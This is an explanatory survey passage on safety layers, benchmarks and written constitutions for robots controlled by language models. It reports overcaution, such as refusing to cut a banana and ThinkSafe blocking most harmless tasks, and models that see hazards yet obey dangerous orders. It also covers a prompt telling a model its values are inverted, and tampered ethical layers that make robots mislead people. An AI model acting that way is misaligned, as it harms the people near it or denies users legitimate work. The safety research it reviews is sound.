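CORE failed in three of the 60 simulated trials, which included safe tasks. In two, the model did not identify the right constraint in time, and in the third, the software placed an obstacle where there was none. No failure came from enforcing a correct constraint. On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of trials, and most of the failures came from misidentifying objects or misjudging where they were.

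The model took about four seconds to analyse an image. Factory safety engineers assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so a person could cover more than six metres in that time. CORE is therefore better suited to recognising that an area is dangerous than to stopping for someone who steps out of a doorway, which needs a faster sensor.

### Labelled sentences and generated checks

Unlike RoboGuard, which still begins with rules that people wrote for the robot, two other recent systems begin with examples. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a neuro-symbolic governor for robot arms, which combines a neural network with an explicit decision rule. In *RoboSafe* (2025), a model writes safety checks as short pieces of code.

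| | RoboGuard | Neuro-symbolic governor | RoboSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply | General rules, with advice on applying them | Sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable, three weights and a threshold | Eight simulated examples and three patterns for rules about timing |
| What the software infers | Constraints for the places and objects in the graph | How likely a described task is to be unacceptable | Which objects are in view, and a check for the next action |
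| How researchers tested it | Simulated maps and a wheeled robot | Written descriptions of tasks for a simulated arm | A household simulator, with two demonstrations on a small arm |

The governor does the least to connect a rule with a scene, because it reads only a written description of the task. A small language model, trained on everyday moral judgements, estimates the probability p that the task is unacceptable. The governor then calculates a risk score:

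R = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − m) + 0.2v

Here, m is the probability of the more likely of the two labels, and v is the variance of the two probabilities. If p is 0.8, m is 0.8 and v is 0.09, which gives a score of about 0.54. The arm carries out the task if the score is below the threshold, and otherwise moves to a safe position.

The language model correctly classified 866 unacceptable descriptions and missed 419, or about 33%. It also rejected 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones. That is too inaccurate for a robot's main safeguard, and the test did not require the model to recognise a scene. "Put the knife on the tray" would get the same score whether the tray was empty or someone's hand was resting on it, unless the description mentioned the hand. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut present the governor as an addition to physical safety controls, and plan to add vision and sensing of nearby people.

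RoboSafe uses the robot's camera. Before each action, a model lists the visible objects and their properties, such as whether they are sharp. It retrieves the most relevant examples from a memory and writes a check for the present situation. Turning on a microwave is dangerous if it contains a metal fork rather than soup, so the check depends on what is inside. Ordinary software runs the check and blocks the action if it finds a hazard.

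A second part of RoboSafe deals with timing. The model might infer from the user's instruction that the robot must turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on. If the robot leaves the stove on, RoboSafe inserts the missing action into the robot's plan. People supplied the general patterns for these rules: one action must come before another, must follow it within a certain number of steps, or must follow it immediately.

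In simulation, RoboSafe blocked most dangerous instructions and still allowed most harmless tasks. These figures are averages for three robot controllers:

| Safeguard | Dangerous instructions carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% |
| AgentSpec, which uses rules people wrote in advance | 66% | 91% |
| ThinkSafe, in which a model judges each action | 8% | 24% |
| RoboSafe | 5% | 89% |

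AgentSpec's fixed rules rarely interfered with harmless tasks but missed most of the dangers. ThinkSafe caught nearly all the dangers but made the robot almost useless. RoboSafe avoided most errors of both kinds, though it still kept the robot from completing about seven in every hundred harmless tasks.

RoboSafe did less well on long tasks where the danger lay in the order or timing of the steps. The controllers produced a safe plan for only 10% of these tasks on their own, and for 37% with RoboSafe. RoboSafe also stopped a real robot arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden block on a figure lying below, but two demonstrations are too few to establish a failure rate.

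The published microwave test was also easier than the general problem. The instruction was to put a fork in the microwave and turn it on, so both the instruction and the robot's record of its own actions revealed the danger. If someone else had left the fork there and closed the door, the camera might have shown only a microwave.

Some designers give the model its rules as text, in a robot constitution, rather than as formulas or code. RoboSafe, by contrast, saves each generated check that runs without a programming error as an example to guide later ones. A check that looks for knives but overlooks scissors would run without error, so RoboSafe would save it too.

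## Does a model with common sense still need written rules?

A model with common sense still needs written rules for whatever common sense doesn't cover, such as how much its robot can lift or which rooms the owner wants it to stay out of. Rules about ordinary dangers add less, because a large model has already learned that hot coffee can scald a child. It is less reliable at detecting on camera that a child is reaching for the cup, and at stopping once it has detected this.

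### How well models recognise danger

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on ASIMOV-2.0, a set of questions. They started with injury reports from American emergency departments and a list of robot limits they wrote with industrial safety standards in mind. Software turned this material into 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 pictures, and people supplied the right answers.

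In one scenario, taken from a real case, a three-year-old puts one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model first picks the most likely injury, here poisoning, from four choices and judges how severe it would be. It then judges how a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother immediately, would change the danger.

| What the model received | What it had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
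| A written scenario | The likeliest injury | Three large models averaged 92.3% |
| A written scenario | Whether the injury would be severe | The same models averaged 88.7% |
| A scenario and a proposed action | How the action would change the risk | The best score was 74% |
| A scenario and a proposed action | How serious any injury would be afterwards | The best score was 66% |
| A video of 5 to 10 seconds | What risk it showed | Accuracy was 27 points lower than on text for Claude Opus 4.1, and 40 points lower for GPT-5 |
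| A picture and the robot's limits | Which objects the robot could safely handle | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The first result shows that these models had a lot of common sense about injuries. But the question "which of these injuries is most likely?" implies that somebody may get hurt, a hint that a robot in a kitchen doesn't get. People also judged that only 6 of the 319 scenarios carried no risk of injury.

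The lower scores for actions matter more for a robot, because it has to choose what to do. The model was right about the effect of the action 74% of the time, well above the 38% it would have scored by always answering "no change". But it still misjudged about one action in four, even with the whole scene described in words.

In the videos, the model also had to find the danger for itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost much less accuracy than the other two large models. Another video question asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were within 0.75 seconds of the human answer on average, which is impressive, but a robot that acted half a second late would fail to stop a child from swallowing a pill. A video generator made the clips. The researchers threw out those that broke the laws of physics, but real footage might still be easier or harder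 to interpret.

The pictures tested whether a model could apply a written limit to what it saw. In one case, the robot could lift 10 kilograms with each arm, had to use both arms for anything between 10 and 20, and could not lift anything heavier. The model had to point to the objects within these limits, judging their weight by eye. In another case, the gripper was a simple clamp, and the model had to choose a grip that would not let the object swing round. People know this problem from picking up a frying pan by the end of its handle, but all three large models chose badly.

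The researchers counted a violation whenever a model pointed to a forbidden object. A model that pointed to nothing would have scored perfectly, so this measure covers misses but not false refusals.

Jindal and colleagues found that models, especially small ones, usually broke fewer limits when they had more time to reason. They then trained one of Google's robotics models on 200 pictures with limits attached. The training examples showed it how to list every object and mark each one as allowed or forbidden before pointing. After training, it broke fewer limits than any other model in the comparison and pointed about as accurately as before.

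### Gemini Robotics 2

Newer models follow written limits much better. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models that includes a planner called Gemini Robotics ER 2. The planner watches video, talks to people and divides a task into steps, then hands each step to another model that moves the robot. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report large gains on two safety tests, one for keeping to physical limits and one for noticing people nearby. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, reproduces the scores that Google published:

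| Model | Following safety instructions | Noticing people within a metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, from April 2026 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

Two general-purpose models followed instructions nearly as well as Google's specialist robotics model, which suggests that a model no longer needs special training for robots to do this well. Written rules are therefore more useful than they were a year earlier, because a designer who writes down a limit can expect a good model to apply it, at least in scenes like those in the test.

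All three stronger models did worse at detecting people. If the score is the share of right answers, the best of them gave a wrong answer about one time in fourteen. Factory scanners avoid this problem because they work without recognising people.

The planner's speed is also a problem. According to Utomo, the version for live video accepts one image per second. A person can walk 1.6 metres between images, which is more than the safety distance in the earlier robot arm example. Hansen and Xu report that the planner halted a humanoid when a person came near and had it resume work once the area was clear. That is useful for a slow robot, but a robot with a fast arm would still need a scanner.

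Google's own guidance is similarly cautious. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the official description of the model, tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including in health care and transport. An earlier version of the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says its models try to stop when people enter the robot's working area, but that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

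Google also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a test for planners that direct other software. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) lists three abilities that the test measures: refusing unsafe tool calls, predicting whether a task is possible, and asking a person for help when uncertain. A tool call is a request for software to do something, such as move the arm. If someone has asked the robot to empty a kettle, and the next tool call would tip the kettle over a sink where a toddler is playing, a safe planner would refuse the call, even though there is nothing wrong with the task itself.

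These are the right abilities to test because each one requires the model to use what it knows to make a decision. Google's launch posts give no scores for them and refer readers to a separate safety report. The high scores for following instructions don't show that a model has these abilities, since it can obey every limit it has been given and still fail to ask about a danger that nobody wrote down.

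### Seeing a danger and going ahead anyway

A robot may harm someone because it missed the danger, saw the danger but planned badly, or planned well but made a mistake carrying out the plan. The AGENTSAFE benchmark scores perception, planning and execution separately. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that it has 45 scenarios, with 1,350 hazardous tasks and 8,100 hazardous instructions that follow the themes of Asimov's Three Laws. The tested models looked at simulated rooms and chose what a simulated robot should do.

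The main failure came between perception and planning. Some models perceived the scene well but refused almost none of the dangerous instructions, so a better camera would not have helped them. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, also concludes from AGENTSAFE that many robots' models perceive hazards but do not use this awareness to plan and act safely.

Scoring the stages separately also prevents clumsiness from being mistaken for caution. In eleven trials, Grover's robot arm fumbled a dangerous order. A test that recorded only whether harm occurred would have counted those trials as safe, though they would have ended in accidents if the arm had had a better gripper.

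Current models do refuse some orders while controlling a robot. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six models four unsafe instructions, and four of the models refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. One of those four, GPT-6 Astra, had refused none of Grover's orders, which included putting a knife in a toy basket. Perhaps this is because mutilation sounds violent in any setting, while the danger in the knife order comes only from combining two harmless objects.

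Telling a model to think about safety can help it apply what it knows. Another benchmark, IS-Bench, required models to deal with hazards in the right order during household tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that prompting the models to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

A written rule could make a robot consider a danger it already understands. But the robot would get the same benefit if its software prompted the model, before each action, to check whether anyone might get hurt. To find out what the text of the rules adds, researchers have to compare a model given only this prompt with one given both the prompt and the rules.

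### Generating a constitution from photographs

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, made a comparison close to this one. They wanted to test robot constitutions. People had written earlier ones by hand, and could not think of every dangerous situation. Sermanet and colleagues therefore had AI models write the rules:

1. They took an ordinary picture of a home or office from a camera on a robot or on a person's head.
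2. A model that handles images and text suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator drew it in.
3. The first model invented several settings for the new picture, and wrote good, bad and neutral instructions for each.
4. It also wrote rules that would prevent the bad ones, for example "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
5. Software combined the rules into a constitution. In the method that worked best, it went through a long list and added a rule only if the constitution did not already cover it and the rule caused no ethical conflict.

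The settings in step 3 matter because the same instruction can be right in one and wrong in another. A demolition robot may pick up the chainsaw to cut through a table leg, but a robot butler clearing the dinner table should leave the chainsaw alone.

The researchers then had a model amend the rules. The model described a situation in which following a rule would go wrong, rewrote the rule to deal with it, and repeated the process. For example, a robot that followed Asimov's First Law literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so an amendment allows it to operate if this minimises harm. After about ten rounds, most rules had become long and quite general.

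This is a sensible way to find gaps, and much faster than waiting for accidents. But it finds only the counterexamples the model can generate, and a robot must still interpret the model's amendments. To "minimise harm", for example, the robot must recognise every harm that might result from operating or waiting.

### How much the text helped

Sermanet and colleagues tested 339 constitutions, some generated and some written by people, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. They described a situation and an instruction to the model, sometimes with a picture, and checked whether its verdict on the instruction matched people's. It matched 83.6% of the time without a constitution and 87.7% of the time with the constitution that did best overall.

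They also ran the test after telling the model that its sense of good and bad was inverted, although it must still follow its constitution strictly. Agreement then fell to 33.6% without a constitution and only to 80.9% with the best one. Results for a few others help to explain these figures:

| Constitution | Characters | Agreement with people | Agreement with inverted values |
|---|---|---|---|
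| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| A short rule about what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules from pictures | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| 32 rules from pictures, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
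| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The last constitution is called the "best" because it had the highest average of the two scores, but the short rule about a good person did slightly better with ordinary values. Amendments greatly improved the 32 rules from pictures but made Asimov's laws worse, so a counterexample does not always lead to a better rule.

Comparing the models that had a constitution with the one that had none is not quite fair, as the researchers acknowledge. They asked the model without rules whether an instruction was undesirable, and the models with rules whether it violated the constitution. The first question is more ambiguous, which puts the model without rules at a disadvantage.

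The three-word constitution "Do no harm" told the model almost nothing new, yet together with a different question it raised agreement by 2.7 points, to 86.3%. The best constitution, with nearly 298,000 characters of rules, raised agreement by 4.1 points, only 1.4 more. The researchers also chose that constitution from 339 candidates using the same questions that they report, which favours whichever constitution happened to suit those questions.

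So the text helped a model with sound values only a little. But both versions of the test prompted the model for a verdict, so they didn't measure whether a rule might help by making a robot stop and check in the first place.

The change of question matters even more when the values are inverted. A model that obeys an order to treat good as bad should give the wrong answer when asked whether something is undesirable. If it had reversed every verdict, its agreement with people would have fallen from 83.6% to 16.4%. It fell to 33.6%, so the model was doing roughly what the researchers told it to do. The model with a constitution had an easier task, because it could compare an instruction with a text without relying on its own judgment of what is undesirable.

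Written rules gave the model something to check that did not depend on its own values. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules, such as "Do not exit the fenced area", are better for this. A robot with bad values can still detect whether it is inside the fence. A rule about what a good person would do doesn't offer this protection, because the model has to apply it using its own faulty judgement.

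The researchers describe the link between specificity and protection as loose. Length is also an imperfect guide, since the 32 rules from science fiction came within two points of the winner on both measures at about a twenty-fourth of its length. The test also assumed that the model would keep obeying its constitution because the prompt told it to. An attacker who could corrupt a robot's values would presumably also tell it to ignore its constitution.

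All these results come from an old model. More recently, *LEASH*, published in November 2026, tested six leading foundation models and two services built for robots. Its safeguards made every planner safer without lowering task success. This shows that current models still benefit from outside help, but because the safeguards include other software as well as a list of rules, it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the written rules.

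### Reasons to keep the rules

Sermanet and colleagues themselves ask why a model whose common sense can generate a constitution shouldn't use that common sense directly. They answer that rules provide a shared standard that people can read and change. They would want common principles for robots even if the rules did not improve the scores.

The small, fast models that suit robots may know too little about safety. A large model can write down its knowledge for a small one to read, which is a good reason to share the text, but sharing it does not guarantee that the models will behave the same way. On questions about everyday injuries, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo scored less than a point apart without a constitution. Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's score and raised GPT-4 Turbo's, leaving them 4.4 points apart. People had labelled only 163 answers in that part of the test, so the gap is about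 seven answers, but there is no sign that the laws made the two models more alike.

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) found larger differences in a test of four language models directing a humanoid that works with people. The models received safety rules based on ISO standards and went through 40 sessions, mostly in text, with some early trials in simulation. The minimum level of safety depended on which model family was directing the robot. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently responded in proportion to the situation. A shared constitution is still useful to people who buy and inspect robots, because they can judge every model's behavior against it.

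Written rules have the advantage of being readable. Sermanet and colleagues had the model cite the rule behind each refusal, so an owner who disagrees can look up rule 29, for example, and change it. But the best constitution in their tests is about as long as a short novel. Few owners would read it, and an owner who changed rule 29 could hardly be sure that none of the other 127 rules repeated the old version in different words. The researchers prefer a medium-length constitution, which lowers agreement by a point or two but takes the robot less time to process.

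The best reason to have written rules is that people can change them to record choices that common sense could not reveal. One generated rule told the robot to avoid touching door handles "without adult supervision". That would make the robot nearly useless in a home, so an owner could delete the rule, but a hospital might want to keep it. Even complete general knowledge of doors, patients and robots would not reveal what the hospital had decided. Nor would it reveal that the robot's left arm should not lift more than 10 kilograms.

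### The fragile banana

Sermanet and colleagues also tried a constitution in live video calls. A person pointed a camera at a table and proposed an action, such as using the tool on the left on whatever was on the chopping board. The model had to work out from the picture what the proposed action was and whether the constitution allowed it.

With a knife on the left and a banana on the board, the model correctly allowed the action and estimated a 0% chance of a violation. When a hand was on the board, it estimated a 92% chance, cited the rule against harming living things, and proposed taking the hand away. Both answers are good, and the wording of the question gave no clue to the danger.

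On another occasion, the model refused to let the person cut a banana because rule 35 protected fragile items. It had recognised the banana and the knife, and a banana is fairly fragile. But it did not account for the rule's purpose, which was to stop a robot from breaking things that people want whole. A person with a banana and a knife probably wants to slice the banana.

In a similar case, the model refused to cut an egg because the egg counted as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues do not treat this as a mistake, since some people object to using animals for food. Unlike the banana case, which required only common sense about food, this one raises a moral question that the robot's owner has to settle by amending the rule.

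The researchers conclude that people have to use constitutions "in tandem with common sense". They give the example of a robot that must obey orders and is told to make as many paperclips as possible. It should understand that nobody wants it to turn the whole universe into paperclips.

This admission is hard to reconcile with the result for inverted values, where the constitution protected people from a model with bad values because the model followed the text. To cut the banana, the model has to ignore the text when it judges that following it would not serve the rule's purpose. A model with bad values could use the same freedom to ignore the rule about the hand. Schauer described the same trade-off for human officials.

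A designer could instead amend rule 35 to exclude food. The rule would then no longer apply to the banana, and the model would gain no extra discretion. But the rule would also stop protecting a wedding cake, which would matter if someone asked the robot to tidy up around one. As with the park rule, new cases would keep turning up.

The robot should probably apply some rules more strictly than others. It could treat the rule against harming living things as fixed, and ask its owner when a less serious rule seems to give a silly result. The owner would occasionally have to answer a trivial question, such as one about a banana, but a corrupted model could not make an exception that allowed the robot to cut a person's hand. Someone must still decide in advance which rules are serious, and the robot must recognise which rule it is about to break.

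### Values and eyesight

A specific rule makes a robot rely less on its model's values, but it still relies just as much on perception. The fence rule works for a model with inverted values only if the robot can find the fence. If snow has covered the fence or someone has left the gate open, the robot may leave the area even while trying to follow the rule.

The tests of constitutions provide little evidence on this question, because they described the scene mostly in words. Sermanet and colleagues note that in their main set of pictures, a model could often classify an instruction without using the picture. They therefore collected a smaller set by hand in which the picture was essential. One question in that set was whether to "place finger under this", which is harmless or dangerous depending on what "this" is.

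They also discuss a robot that receives only text and is told to deliver the cake on its back to a particular person. The cake is really a bomb. In their view, no constitution can prevent the delivery, because the robot has no trustworthy evidence about what it is carrying. Even a specific rule against delivering bombs wouldn't help, because the robot would believe it was following the rule.

Simple arithmetic shows how much each kind of improvement might help. Suppose a robot receives 100 dangerous orders and notices the danger in 70. Suppose also that when it notices a danger, its chance of refusing equals the rate of agreement in the tests by Sermanet and colleagues. This simplification is generous, because those rates also cover harmless instructions. A better camera and better software might raise the number of dangers it notices to 90.

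| Model | Orders refused if it notices 70 dangers | Orders refused if it notices 90 dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary values, no constitution | 59 | 75 |
| Ordinary values, best constitution | 61 | 79 |
| Inverted values, no constitution | 24 | 30 |
| Inverted values, best constitution | 57 | 73 |

With ordinary values, the constitution prevents two or three dangerous acts in the first column, while better perception alone prevents about 17. With inverted values, the constitution prevents 33 and better perception alone about seven. Designers should therefore improve perception first if they trust the model's values, and work on the rules first if they don't.

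## Does keeping the rules apart from the controller make a robot more trustworthy?

People can read, check and change separate rules more easily than rules built into a controller, but separation does not help a robot recognise when a rule applies. Separation can also make the robot easier to misuse, because an attacker may need to alter only one small component.

### Proving that a rule layer follows its rules

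A rule layer can be small enough for engineers to check every decision it could make, which nobody can do for a whole robot. They use a model checker, a program that tests whether a chosen statement holds for every combination of inputs the software might receive. Ordinary testing covers only the combinations engineers think to try.

Bremner and colleagues checked the part of their Ethical Layer that applies Asimov's laws. This part receives a set of possible tasks and the results of comparing them: which would leave the human safer, which would come closer to carrying out an order, and which would be safer for the robot. The model checker supplied every possible set of results, and the team proved three statements about the robot's choice:

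- The robot never chooses a task if it has calculated that another would be safer for the human.
- It passes over a task that would carry out an order better only if that task would put the human in more danger.
- It passes over a task that would be safer for itself only if that task would be worse for the human or for the order.

In simplified notation, the statement about human safety is:

G(B(chosen(t₁)) -> !C(safer_for_human(t₂, t₁)))

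As in RoboGuard's constraints, G means "always" and ! means "not". B means "the robot believes" and C means "the robot has calculated". So whenever the robot believes that t₁ is its chosen task, it has not calculated that t₂ would be safer for the human.

With two tasks, each proof took less than a minute. With three, the number of combinations grew so fast that the team gave up after a week. It succeeded only after assuming that if A is safer than B and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C. Each proof then took about three days. The team considered three tasks enough, although the robot chose among five in the rescue trials. This kind of proof suits a few ranked rules, but would be very hard to extend to a constitution with 128 rules in ordinary language.

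The formula doesn't include the human's actual position. In the trials, the experimenters told the robot which object was dangerous. If they had named the wrong one, the robot could have let the "human" walk into danger, and all three statements would still have been true. The proof also assumes that the comparisons between tasks are correct. The software treats two tasks as equally safe if both leave the human outside a set distance from the danger, which was 1.5 metres in most of the trials. The proof would be just as valid if that distance were one centimetre.

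Dennis and colleagues had also tried to prove something about the world. They rebuilt the Bristol consequence engine for a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle, a robot and two "humans". They could not prove that neither "human" ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the "human" it needed to reach. They did prove that if the robot believed that a "human" was in danger and that it had a safe path to that "human", it never came to believe that the "human" had fallen in. Even this result depended partly on the layout of the grid, in which the robot never had to choose between two "humans" it could reach.

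Bremner and colleagues also report that the grid gave very different probabilities from those in the experiments with real robots. They attribute part of the difficulty to the original program, in which the ethical code was so entangled with everything else that it was hard to extract an accurate model for checking. For their own system, they wrote the rules as a separate module and used software to translate it automatically for the model checker. This is a good argument for separation, and it doesn't depend on how well the robot sees.

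A proof about beliefs is still useful because it rules out one possible cause of an accident. If a robot with a verified layer hurts someone, investigators already know that the layer ranks its options correctly, so they can concentrate on the inputs it received and the distances people chose. RoboGuard's theorem gives a similar assurance about plans and constraints.

### Adding a model of the world to the proof

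In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose a three-part approach to proving claims about an AI system's effects on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Other people can then audit the proof.

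For the peanut rule, the specification might say that the chance of a delivery harming a guest must stay below one in a million. The verifier would then have to prove something about the guest's health, and the world model would need to include bowls, peanuts, allergies and what guests do with food. The proof would hold for the guest as the model describes them. For the real guest, the most that anyone could conclude is:

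P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the world model is adequate) + P(the world model is inadequate)

Suppose the verifier proves the limit of one in a million, but the model leaves out something important in one delivery in a thousand. The guarantee for real deliveries is then only about one in a thousand. The true rate of harm could be much lower, since many omissions would do no damage, but the proof could not show this. A better world model could improve the guarantee far more than a stricter proof, which would hardly change it.

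An explicit model at least lets people look for what is missing. Someone reading its list of hazards may notice that allergies aren't on it, which would be difficult if the model were encoded in a neural network's weights. Engineers can also compare the model's predictions with what actually happens. Bremner and colleagues describe a related method in which a monitor watches the robot at work and reacts if the surroundings violate an assumption used in the proof. The monitor depends on sensors too, so it would detect a person walking faster than the model allows but not an allergy that nobody recorded.

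The proposal is more promising for robots in warehouses than in homes. Engineers can reasonably hope to model a warehouse because they choose its shelves, vehicles and staff training. A model of everything that might harm a visitor to a home would have to express much of common sense mathematically.

### Changing a rule and changing what the robot notices

An owner can edit a written rule in a minute, whereas changing what a neural network has learned usually means training and testing it again. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a factory that wants its robots to freeze when people are around and a hospital that needs them to keep working near people. Both could buy the same robot and give it different rules.

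Bremner and colleagues demonstrated such an amendment by adding two rules that applied only when Asimov's laws did not settle the choice. If the "human" was far from danger, the robot should prefer the meeting point where it could wait longest. If the "human" was close to danger, it should prefer the shortest walk, because a walking robot may fall over. In the trial of the waiting rule, the robot stood on the "human's" path before the "human" arrived, instead of approaching from the side as it had previously.

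But the new rules referred to waiting times and walking distances, so the simulator had to calculate both. Other concepts would be much harder to add. Dennis and Fisher point out that a later version of GenEth, which ran on a simulated NAO, scored both "readiness" and "good". Readiness depends mostly on battery charge, so an owner could make that rule stricter by changing a number. For a stricter rule about good to be useful, the owner might also have to improve how the robot detects what is good for somebody.

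Suppose the owner adds the rule "do not vacuum when someone has a headache". A robot with a fixed list of concepts can reject the rule because nothing in its world model corresponds to a headache. This is disappointing, but the owner knows the robot won't follow the rule. A foundation model will probably accept the rule and give a verdict on every scene, even if it is bad at recognizing headaches. Before relying on the rule, the owner would need to check the robot's verdicts on recorded scenes with known answers. Few owners will want to do this for every edit, so manufacturers would probably have to supply the scenes and a clear warning when the robot does badly.

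Readable rules also help people reconstruct what a robot did. Bremner and colleagues' recorder stores the positions of people and objects, the options the robot considered, the score for each option, the robot's beliefs, the rule it used and the time of each entry. An earlier version of the Ethical Layer combined the scores into a single number, which was harder for people to follow. After an accident, investigators could compare the record with a video. If the record put the person two metres from a hot stove and the video showed her leaning on it, they would know the rule had used a false position. If the layer received no information about a danger, the record would not include it, so investigators would still need the video.

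A company with many robots may prefer to keep the rules on a central server, so that it can change them for every robot at once. The robots will sometimes act on an old copy. If a robot checks for changes once an hour, a new rule will take half an hour on average to reach it. That delay hardly matters for a rule about which carpet to clean first, but it does matter for a rule about an allergy recorded ten minutes before lunch.

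### A small component to tamper with

People with bad intentions can also take advantage of how easy a rule layer is to change. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with a version of the shell game, in which a player has to guess which cup hides a ball. Two NAO robots moved around an arena with two buttons, one earning a reward and the other a penalty. The experimenters told the robot with the Ethical Layer which button earned the reward. The other robot, which played the human, headed for one of the buttons without this information.

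The layer predicted where the "human" was going and what would happen if the robot did nothing, went to a button or pointed at one. Originally, the robot pointed out the right button when the "human" approached the wrong one, and otherwise left the "human" alone. A small change to the software made the robot competitive, so that it went to the rewarding button itself regardless of what the "human" was doing. Another small change made it aggressive, and it directed the "human" to the losing button although it gained nothing.

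Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", because helping and harming someone require the same predictions. A robot that can predict that you will follow its advice can use that prediction to guide or mislead you. The experiment shows how much a small change can do once someone has access to the code, but not how hard it would be for an outsider to get that access.

The paper considers three ways this might happen. A dishonest manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits customers, an owner or a support engineer could choose bad settings, or a hacker could change the rules in a whole fleet of driverless cars. Hacking worries Vanderelst and Winfield most. They argue that a car with explicit ethics is easier to turn into a weapon than one without, because a few rules control its behaviour. Cars without explicit ethics are also open to attack.

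They recommend guarding against bad settings by building the rules in so that neither owners nor support staff can change them. This would protect people from a careless edit, but it would also remove one of the main reasons for having an external rule base, because the hospital could no longer adapt its robot without going back to the manufacturer. A less drastic answer is to divide the rules by how much harm a change could do. An owner might be free to edit a rule about carpets, while two authorised people would have to approve a change to the rule against injuring people, much like the two-key permission in Arkin's governor.

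The danger of a corrupted layer also depends on what it can make the robot do. The Bristol layers could choose an action for the robot, because a layer that only blocks actions cannot rescue anyone. That power allowed the altered robot to mislead the "human". A corrupted layer that can only block actions may let through a dangerous action the controller proposed, or stop the robot at a bad moment, but it cannot produce a harmful plan of its own. Giving up rescues seems sensible for a robot that carries bowls around a house, but a robot that has to catch patients when they fall needs a layer that can choose actions, and that layer needs stronger protection.

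Vanderelst and Winfield also suggest encrypting the rules, or having the robot confirm with a secure server that the rules are genuine. In an earlier version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) proposed that a failed check should disable the robot. In the 2018 version, a failed check disables only the ethical rules, and the robot carries on without them. Either response could be dangerous if the network goes down while the robot is lifting a patient out of bed. It would be better for the robot to keep the last approved rules on board, put the patient down safely and accept no new task until it could complete the check.

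The authors also changed their overall verdict between the two versions. In 2016 they still advocated ethical robots and asked for laws to prevent misuse, but in 2018 they had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all.

### Rules in the operating system

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, address tampering by putting the rules where they are harder to remove. They imagine terrorists who steal a military robot with excellent ethical controls. If those controls are just another program running on top of the operating system, the thieves can delete them and keep a working robot. They therefore want every robot's operating system to contain an "ethical substrate" that separates the sensors and motors from all higher-level software. Every plan, action and newly installed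 program would have to pass through it.

In another of their stories, this one without a thief, a hospital company installs a new empathy program in robots that care for dying patients. The robot caring for one patient knows that his young daughter will almost certainly end up on the streets after he dies. A television drama playing in his room gives the program the idea of making and selling illegal drugs to support a family, and the program instructs the robot to do so.

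They turned a simplified version of this story into logic to show how a check on each program separately can miss a conflict between them:

1. The empathy program requires the robot to take care of the patient's needs.
2. Another program has recorded that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to earn any.
3. The robot's general knowledge includes that giving money requires having some, that the only remaining way to get it is to sell drugs, and that selling drugs is illegal.
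4. The robot's designers have forbidden illegal acts.

Each program passes when the software checks it alone. But a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical statements, finds a contradiction when it combines all four points, so the substrate can reject the new program before the robot acts.

The demonstration is a good argument for checking everything together, but the substrate detected the conflict only because somebody had supplied the fact that selling drugs was illegal. In a footnote, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention that the robot might instead invent an equally addictive drug that the law did not yet cover. The same check would then find no illegal act.

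Their own system did not yet meet their requirement. The robot used its ethical reasoning only when the software judged a situation to be ethically charged, so if the software missed the moral side of a situation, no check took place. When every action passes through the substrate, the check no longer depends on that judgment. This is an improvement for robots like Grover's arm, which carried out dangerous orders that its model would decline when asked about them. But the substrate must still work out what each action means, and a false description of the scene would cause errors there as easily as in any other layer.

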